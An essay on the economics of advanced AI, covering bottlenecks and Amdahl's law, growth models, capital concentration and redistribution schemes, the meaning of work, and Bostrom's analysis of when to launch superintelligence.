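Physical work may be the hardest to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks a toddler does easily, such as picking up an unfamiliar object, are often harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as algebra. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a theory of economic growth. It calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of doing a little more of it. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, the economy will keep needing human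 labour however much computing power it has. The paper assumes that such tasks exist and doesn't show that robots will never learn to do them.

### How a small bottleneck limits a large speed-up

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, nine of them spent on research that AI can do 100 times faster and one spent waiting for patients' results. AI cuts the research to about a month, but the wait still takes a year. The whole project now takes about thirteen months, so it is only about nine times faster.

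If steps that take up a share *p* of a process's original time become *k* times faster with AI, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does it 100 times faster | If AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

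Once AI does nine tenths of the work 100 times faster, making that work instant would add very little. Shortening the tenth that AI couldn't speed up would help much more. Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up fits this arithmetic if trials take about one of the original ten years. If they took five, even instant research would only get each drug to patients twice as fast.

### Baumol's cost disease

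Bottlenecks in an economy also change prices and move people between jobs. Economists call the result Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. The economics blogger Coey (2025) explained it using houses and computer code as examples.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers can each build one house or write one program a year. People always want equal numbers of each, so 50 workers build houses and 50 write programs. If programming becomes 100 times more productive, one worker can write enough programs to match the 99 houses the others build. Output almost doubles, but further gains in programming can hardly raise it, because even if writing programs took no labor, 100 workers could build only 100 houses.

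Suppose people buy equal numbers of houses and computer programs, which at first cost the same. If programmers become a hundred times more productive and builders don't improve, a house will cost as much as a hundred programs, and programming will shrink from half of all spending to about 1 per cent. The industry with the fastest progress therefore ends up mattering least to further growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI and concluded that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If surgeons remain essential to hip operations, those operations will become more expensive compared with anything AI can make.

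The example assumes that people never accept more programs in place of a house. Economists measure willingness to substitute one good for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. When σ is zero, people use the two goods in fixed proportions. Spending shifts towards whatever is improving slowly if σ is below one, and towards whatever is improving fast if σ is above one. In the latter case, a booming industry can drive growth in the rest of the economy. Coey pointed out that the workers will not necessarily all end up building houses.

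### Why some models predict explosive growth

Economic growth of 2 per cent a year doubles output in about 35 years. Growth of 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, doubles it in under three. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, found that standard economic models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks.

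Labour is the one major input that investment can't easily multiply. A country can use this year's output to build more factories next year, but without more workers, each extra factory adds less than the one before. People could build AI workers and robots, so a country could double its factories and workforce together and get double the output. That would give fast, steady growth. If AI also does the research, the machines keep improving, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within twenty years. No real economy can become infinite, so economists take such a result to mean that growth would speed up until it hit some limit that the model leaves out.

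The cautious economists use much the same equations. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth also explodes if machines take over every task. But Jones and Tonetti assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is well below one. Each task is then a "weak link", and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by (1 / (1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ / (1 − σ).

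| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely productive thinking work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, machines that did half of all paid work for free would raise output by only about 18 per cent. The gain is surprisingly small partly because the calculation leaves every other task unchanged. It would be larger if the replaced workers took other jobs, as the programmers did when they started building houses. Even so, the table shows that the gain depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for tasks that only people have ever done.

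Their long-run results depend on whether any human tasks remain. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of the economy but could never do the other 5 per cent, output would rise to about 3.6 times its old level (again with σ at 0.3). Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining jobs, such as running a kindergarten or calming a patient with dementia. Such an economy would be much richer than today's and many goods would be abundant, but it would not be post-scarcity in the strong sense.

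### Recent forecasts

Jones and Tonetti ran their model under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, in which machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

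An earlier draft from January 2026 put the gain at 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. People still quote those figures, although Jones and Tonetti warned that they would probably change. Their weakest input is the speed of past automation, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT. If the true speed was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the smallest historical lead of machines over people that fits their data falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The general argument about weak links still holds, but the exact dates aren't very reliable.

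Other cautious estimates cover shorter periods. Jones and Tonetti cite a calculation by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points. Both date from 2024, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. Jones also pointed out, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

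The optimists reply that computers never replaced the people who used them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation arrives too late even in Jones's fastest scenario, which the blogger gives as 13 per cent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that machines take over new tasks fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement to weak links. The optimists think AI will soon strengthen or remove them, while the economists mostly extrapolate from earlier machines that could do neither.

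### Can AI speed up its own development?

Many optimists expect AI research to be the first field that machines take over completely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and considers it on track to do most of their research within a few years. Optimists hope that better AI will do better research, which will produce still better AI, so that years of progress might take months.

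Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures these returns by how many times the thing researchers are trying to improve doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is above one and slows if it is below one. The paper adds that AI has to become more efficient to run as well as smarter. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, much as a growing population supplies more human ones.

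Extra researchers may still have to wait for computing power, because AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. In a version of the model that allowed for the growing size of important experiments, they could hardly do so at all (the elasticity of substitution, σ, was close to zero). The paper calls its conclusions "highly sensitive" to how AI research works, and its sample of four companies is small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of data and human labour as other possible bottlenecks.

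Amodei expected the loop to matter less than people imagine, because it would supply more intelligence to a world that was short of other things. Even a very fast loop inside AI companies would not by itself build a hospital, but it could produce systems that are much better at designing robots that might build one.

### The record in late 2026

AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof with software that checks every step (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described AI-written proofs from both Anthropic and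 OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain calculations, open since the late 1970s. Amodei's criteria for powerful AI, set out two years earlier, included the ability to prove unsolved theorems.

Biology has moved more slowly. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped to design. OpenAI said 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, November 2026). This is impressive for a model that was not built specifically for biology, but binding to a target is only an early step towards a medicine. Researchers still have to find out whether the protein does anything useful in a living body, is safe and can be manufactured.

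American productivity growth looks ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that businesses outside farming produced 2.1 per cent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). In December it revised the figure to 2.4 per cent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent.

Productivity in that quarter alone grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau's estimate a month earlier was 3.6 per cent. Manufacturing output per hour is a better test of the idea that machines will soon build more machines, and it fell by 0.1 per cent over the year.

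### Why discoveries and productivity can diverge

Mathematics is close to an ideal case for AI. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or building permit, and a computer can check it quickly. Almost none of Amodei's limiting factors apply, so progress in mathematics shows how capable the systems are but is little guide to how quickly they can change a hospital. A proof also adds almost nothing to measured output when it appears, because productivity figures count goods and services that people produce for sale, and proofs generally aren't sold.

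Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive. Even if they were right, scientists are a small part of the workforce, and their results can take years to reach a factory or a clinic. Companies also have to reorganise before they gain much from a new technology, and the paid hours their employees spend on training and failed experiments can hold productivity down at first.

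Large productivity gains can also be hard to see in national figures when they reach only some workers and arrive gradually. Suppose AI lets a tenth of all workers produce 20 per cent more, and takes four years to reach them. National output per hour rises by about 2 per cent over that period, or half a percentage point a year. That annual gain is smaller than the Bureau's revision to a single quarter.

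These explanations are reasonable, but people could use them to excuse disappointing figures indefinitely, so it matters how long the delay is supposed to last. The figures can't yet settle the argument. Productivity growth of 2.4 per cent is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, in which growth barely changes for decades. It is also consistent with the view of most optimists, who expect explosive growth only after AI has taken over far more work than it does now. It fits badly with Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, which starts with the economy already growing at 4.2 per cent a year.

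### What each camp expects next

The optimists next predict that AI will do most AI research within a few years. Many cautious economists could accept this without changing their forecasts, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy. The camps disagree more clearly about what happens afterwards. By 2030, growth should still be close to 2 per cent a year if the historical pattern holds, and above 6 per cent if the whole economy has begun to behave like the computer industry. Several years of rapid productivity growth in factories and on building sites would be strong evidence for the optimists, as would a series of new drugs that each got through trials in a year. If AI were doing nearly all the research at AI companies by 2030 and none of this had happened, that would be strong evidence that weak links limit growth.

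Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large economic gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but damaging a single link can do great harm. Using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory wouldn't require robots that can do jobs like running a kindergarten. On this view, some of the worst dangers of advanced AI could arrive well before most of the abundance, which complicates the case for speed.

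## What would stay scarce, who would own the rest and how people would live

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told The Economist in July 2026 that he expects robots to produce so much by 2036 that money will stop mattering. He had briefly become the world's first trillionaire a month earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, quotes him as saying "You want money for goods and services". Musk thinks money will have no purpose once machines supply more of both than anyone could use.

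The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, replied that money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (Khosla Ventures), he expected AI to do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs within 25 years, and thought that markets left to themselves would then produce both abundance and widening inequality. He was still optimistic, because he thought Western capitalism exists "by permission of democracy" and voters can insist on a share of the abundance.

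Khosla also wrote that no technology chief executive was likely to own close to a controlling interest in a company this powerful. Musk has more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

### What money would still buy

Musk is wrong because factories can't make everything people want. The economist Fred Hirsch pointed out in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth can't supply some goods to everyone, because their value depends on having more or better than other people. He called these positional goods. A degree, for example, stops giving job applicants an advantage once they all have one. Other goods, such as natural beaches and paintings by Vermeer, are scarce because no more of them can be made.

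Suppose a bay has ten houses, and a hundred households would like to live there. Each will spend up to a quarter of its income on rent. The ten richest households get the houses, and the rent settles just above the most that the eleventh-richest will pay. If that household earns £100,000 a year, the rent is a little over £25,000 a year.

| What changes | The eleventh household's highest offer | Who lives in the bay |
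|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £25,000 | The ten richest |
| Every income rises tenfold | £250,000 | The same ten |
| Everything except the houses becomes free | £100,000 | The same ten |
| Everything else becomes free and all incomes are equal | The same as everyone else's | Money can't settle it |

If everything else became free, rents on the bay would quadruple, because households would have nothing else to spend their income on. Money would matter less for buying basics such as bread and more for getting a home on the bay. If everyone's only income were the same government cheque, residents would need a lottery or a waiting list to allocate the homes, because everyone could offer the same rent.

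Someone can also lose a positional good without getting poorer. If the tenth-richest household's salary stays the same while its neighbours' investments grow tenfold, it will have to leave the bay, even though its groceries are cheaper than ever.

Land itself is plentiful. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture. People pay for particular places, often to be near other people or their work. A world without jobs would at least remove the need to live near an office, and most people could be perfectly happy without a house in the Bay Area.

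Other contests are harder to ignore. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) lists military equipment, legal services and marketing among the goods that people want largely to outdo someone else. If both sides in a lawsuit get ten times as much legal help, neither is necessarily closer to winning. Attention is limited too. AI can produce a million new songs a day, but people still have only 24 hours a day to listen to them.

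Political power is the most important of these goods, because whoever has it can decide how to share out the others. It stays scarce even when the law gives everybody one vote, since people can't all have more influence than their neighbours. People with money to spare and little left to buy in the shops may well spend it on influence.

### From full automation to extreme inequality

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried to work out who would own a fully automated economy. They started from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating over the generations unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs break it up, because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns on their savings.

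Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A hammer needs a worker to use it, so as owners buy more hammers, each extra one earns less, while workers become more valuable and their wages rise. Workers therefore get much of the benefit of other people's saving. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view, at least for the United States, finding that machines have not been an easy substitute for labour.

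With full automation, robots could use tools without human workers, so extra robots would stay useful. The share of national income that goes to owners of capital, historically between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, would rise towards 100 per cent.

Inequality would then depend on who owns the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and all wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would also rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

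Not all wealth would earn the same return. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and an old house contributes nothing to making robots. This half owns about 1 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, while the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income would be about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same interest from then on.

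In practice, they expect the gap to keep growing. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and both earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests all the income, while the other spends a quarter of it, so the second fortune grows by 15 per cent a year. After fifty years the first fortune is about eight times the second. Today the spender's children could make up some of the difference by working, but in a fully automated economy their labour would be worth almost nothing.

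The same applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by bringing in modern equipment for workers who were producing far less than they could. If production no longer needs workers, they lose that advantage, and a country's income will depend mostly on how much capital it started with.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global, because robot factories could be built almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after eight or nine years at a return of 5 per cent a year, and in less than one year at 100 per cent.

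They gave no date for this, and they forecast inequality, not poverty. In a note added in January 2026, they allowed that people might still work and that wages might be very high. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz said he would happily live in a world where others owned galaxies if he were a thousand times richer and did not age. He worried more that wealth turns into power and that the most capable AI systems might end up owning the capital themselves.

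### Objections to the forecast and the tax

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepted that AI could raise the share of income that goes to capital, but he saw no good reason to expect that share to reach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either people would have to be worse value than machines at every task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour for ever.

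Capital would grow for ever only if one more machine were always worth buying. Fast progress makes that condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent annual return, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price a year to be worth building. Once returns fall below that level, investment only replaces what wears out, and capital's share of income might settle at 60 or 80 per cent.

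This is a good objection to the claim that capital's share of income would reach 100 per cent, but it does much less to answer the underlying worry about inequality. If capital's share settled at 80 per cent and half the population owned almost no company shares, the country would still be more unequal than any today.

Albrecht also argued that a capital tax would fall on workers. Suppose savers insist on keeping 5 per cent a year. If the government takes half of their returns, they will pay only for machines that earn at least 10 per cent before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. Even a worldwide tax would not prevent this, since savers could spend their money instead of investing it. The damage is worse when machines can replace workers more easily and when savers supply new capital more readily.

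Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth, and by more than the same tax would today. They think slower growth would be worth accepting to keep both income and power widely spread. They also describe a flat tax on spending, with the proceeds shared equally. This tax wouldn't discourage saving, but they doubt it would stop ownership of capital from concentrating.

Whether workers lose overall depends on how much income still comes from wages. If they earn £10 of every £100 the economy produces, and the tax cuts their wages by a fifth, they lose £2, which the government could easily make up from the other £90. If they earn £60, the same cut costs them £12, which is much harder to make up from the remaining £40. So Albrecht's argument is stronger for the next couple of decades, though Trammell and Patel's is stronger for the world they were describing.

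Others object that people will always pay for human company and human performances, even if a concert by robots sounds the same. Trammell showed in Forethought's follow-up essay that even a mild taste for human work could keep wages high. As robots make everything else plentiful, musicians stay scarce and spending shifts towards them, an example of Baumol's cost disease that benefits workers.

He still expected labour's share to fall, for two main reasons. First, people who spend an evening at a concert give up time with something machines may have made far more enjoyable. Second, inventors keep finding substitutes, even for products people love. The original Coca-Cola had more than half of the American soft-drink market in 1940 and has less than a fifth now.

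The comparison with soft drinks doesn't entirely persuade me that people will feel the same way about nurses, teachers or priests. But human-made goods would have to become a very large part of the economy to support everyone. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of American output today. If the public prefers a few stars, most performers will also earn little.

Capital's share of American income has already been rising, as Trammell and Patel expect. They note that it recently reached 44 per cent in businesses outside farming. On a measure that covers the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). Neither figure shows that AI is the cause, and workers' share is still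 far from zero.

### When nobody needs your work

Khosla relies on voters to share out the gains. Voters have had a good deal more bargaining power because employers and governments needed them. Trade unions won shorter hours partly because their members could stop work, and governments have needed people to pay taxes and serve in armies. If machines do the work and the fighting, a strike would no longer disrupt much.

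*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares the result to states that live off oil or other natural resources. Governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes tend to pay less attention to what citizens want. In a state run largely by AI, elections might continue but have less and less effect, and the government could predict and prevent protests.

Some economists model redistribution as a way for a ruling elite to avoid a revolution. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), the elite shares just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. Promises it makes under threat aren't credible once the threat has passed, unless institutions such as the right to vote secure them. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over. Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, governments extended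 the vote when revolution looked more likely.

In this model, an elite would have no reason to share anything if robot soldiers made revolt hopeless. That is too bleak a view of people, since rich countries look after citizens with severe disabilities who have never been able to work and could not start a revolution. But most voters in those countries work, and anyone there might need the same help one day, so we don't know how generous an elite would be if it needed nobody.

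Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that people may have power because they can do damage, as well as because they are useful, and that AI might give more people the ability to do damage. Just as people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit, they say, societies could find new ways to keep power spread out when work no longer does so.

This is a strange basis for democracy. One commenter on their essay pointed out that an engineered virus threatens people far more than it threatens a government that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens in this way would also have a strong reason to watch them constantly.

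Mowshowitz argues that without any such power, support for people who own nothing would be charity, whether from the state or private donors. He expects it to be cheap. If output reaches $1 million per person in fifty years, as Khosla guesses, 5 per cent of it would give everyone $50,000 a year, and someone who owned galaxies would hardly notice the cost. But people who depend on charity can do nothing if it stops, so the rights they obtain while employers and governments still need them matter a great deal.

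### Who pays, who decides and what holds them to it

Several proposals aim to share the gains. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Musk's "universal high income" is meant to be far more generous. A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them dividends. Under a windfall commitment, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed this idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

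| Scheme | Who pays | Who decides | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers, and increasingly owners of capital | The legislature | A law, which a later legislature can repeal |
| Universal high income (Musk) | Owners through tax, or anyone holding cash | The government that sends the cheques | Nothing yet |
| Public fund by compulsion (Sanders) | Shareholders of the largest AI companies | Congress | Public ownership of the shares, until a government sells them |
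| Public fund by gift (OpenAI) | OpenAI's shareholders | The company and the White House | Nothing until the shares change hands |
| Windfall commitment | The company, if it makes a fortune | The company | A contract, if someone is able to enforce it |

The main difficulty with a basic income is finding something to tax. Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which full automation would shrink. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the gains to go instead to whoever owns the computers and robots that AI needs. They conclude that only two kinds of policy are likely to reduce inequality for long: a basic income funded by taxing capital, and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the capital itself.

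I think owning capital is safer for people than receiving government payments, because a government can cut a payment in any budget but would have to confiscate a share. However, someone who sells their share and spends the money may have no way to earn it back, so the scheme might need to forbid selling.

Musk has been vague about who would pay for a universal high income. He told The Economist that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax". But he also said that governments should just "issue people cheques", because falling prices would be a bigger problem than rising ones. In PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives*, he says that prices will drop when the supply of goods grows faster than the supply of money.

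This works up to a point. If output doubles, a government can double the amount of money without raising prices and give the new money to everyone equally. But the money is useful only if the owners of the robots want it for what the robots make. Musk's plan would therefore fail if money really meant nothing to them by 2036, because they would have no reason to accept it.

The public wealth funds are more concrete. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan in June 2026. Newsday reported that his bill would put half of the largest AI companies into public ownership. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes him as wanting enough votes and board seats "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". Sanders put the fund's value at nearly $7 trillion. An annual payout of 4 per cent would give each American a little over $800 a year.

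OpenAI has offered much less. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a gift of 1 to 5 per cent of the company's shares. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported that President Trump was also interested in a public stake, though the government had no legal mechanism for taking one. At a valuation of $850bn, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth a one-time sum of about $125 for each American.

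These sums are small because today's AI companies are worth far less than they would be if they delivered the promised abundance. A fund would matter much more if their value rose a hundredfold, and the public would do far better to own shares before that happened than to try to tax the gains afterwards. A gift of shares is also more credible than a promise of future profits, because the company can't easily take it back.

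But owning shares also gives a government a reason to want the companies to make money. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), Ethan Zuckerman suspects that this is part of the attraction for OpenAI and Anthropic, which may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Sanders wants public ownership to restrain the companies, but it could just as easily make the public complicit in what they do.

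Hardly any of this would reach people outside the United States. A windfall commitment could, because a company can give its money to anyone. Without one, a farmer in Malawi, who has no vote in American elections and owns no American shares, would depend on the goodwill of a foreign government or company. Anyone who claims that AI will end poverty everywhere has to explain why that government or company would pay.

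### Life without necessary work

Even with a generous and secure income, people would lose whatever else they got from work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay and benefits. A third valued the work itself, for reasons such as a sense of purpose or contributing to society, and others cared most about the company of other people or status.

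Most respondents said they would leave their job if guaranteed their present salary, but a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120 per cent of it. Rich and poor respondents gave much the same answers. People who worked mainly for money said they would spend their time on leisure and travel, while 57 per cent of those who valued the work itself said they would volunteer or care for someone.

The survey asked people to imagine leaving their own job while the rest of the world carried on. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a more extreme case, a "solved world" in which technology can do everything better than people can. Machines would take over paid work and remove the practical reason for much of what people do in their spare time. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain. A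 robot might even be better than parents at comforting their child.

Bostrom thought such a life could still be very good. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now and have richer experiences. They could do things for their own sake, as people already do when they dance. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they follow the rules instead of carrying the ball to the hole, because they want to play the game. Some purposes might survive without anyone inventing them, because other people care who does a thing. For example, a friend who wants you at her wedding wouldn't accept a robot in your place, even if it behaved better.

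But many people want to be needed, and a game can't give them that. A nurse who values helping patients could go on nursing in a solved world, but if machines gave better care, her patients would be accepting worse care for her sake. The volunteering and caring that many of Jacobs's respondents would turn to have the same problem. Bostrom also considered changing people's minds so that they never felt bored or useless. The nurse would then no longer mind, but her patients still wouldn't need her.

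His point about friendship is the best answer to this. Some patients would still want a human beside them, and friends and families would still want each other. That might well be enough for people who have good friends and a loving family. It offers less to a lonely person whose job is the main reason anyone is glad to see them. A society could try to keep some jobs for people by banning machines from them, but few patients would agree to a riskier hip operation so that a surgeon could feel useful.

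## The claim that delay costs lives

Andreessen argued that delay would lead to deaths, but he left out the deaths that AI might cause. Nick Bostrom tried to count both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He asked when people alive today should want superintelligence to start up, supposing they care only about how long and how well they live. He found that, on many assumptions, they should accept a risk of death that would horrify most of them, and should rarely want to wait more than a few years. This shocked some of his admirers, because he had warned about existential risk for more than two decades.

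### The surgery analogy

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom compares the decision whether to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient, but success would bring many years of better health. The right choice depends on how dangerous the operation is, how long the patient can last without it and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette, a game anyone can safely refuse to play. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because refusing superintelligence doesn't keep anyone safe for long.

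Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. That is true of everyone now alive, but ordinary deaths happen one at a time, and other people go on living. Bostrom sets this difference aside by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts people whose existence depends on our choice.

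### When launching raises life expectancy

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left to live, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and that this rate will never rise. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

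The launch risk, *x*, is the probability that starting up superintelligence causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, which is more than 40. The threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one third.

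The general version uses the mortality hazard, which is the chance per year that a living person dies. If the hazard stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. Call the hazard *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

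x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after success were twice as good, the threshold for a 20-year gain would rise from 33 to 67 per cent. For a life of 1,400 years it would rise only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent, because the extra years alone already bring it close to 100 per cent.

In this model, only someone nearly certain of disaster would prefer never to launch, and most published estimates of the danger are well below 97 per cent. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50 per cent. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field: 10 per cent over the next 20 years, and on another occasion more than 50 per cent. Bensinger and colleagues themselves,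 writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

### How long to wait

Of course, people don't have to choose between now and never. If safety research lowers the launch risk, waiting may be better than either. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is p₀e^(−rt). The number of years that a person can expect to live is then

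E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part of the sum is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years they would then live.

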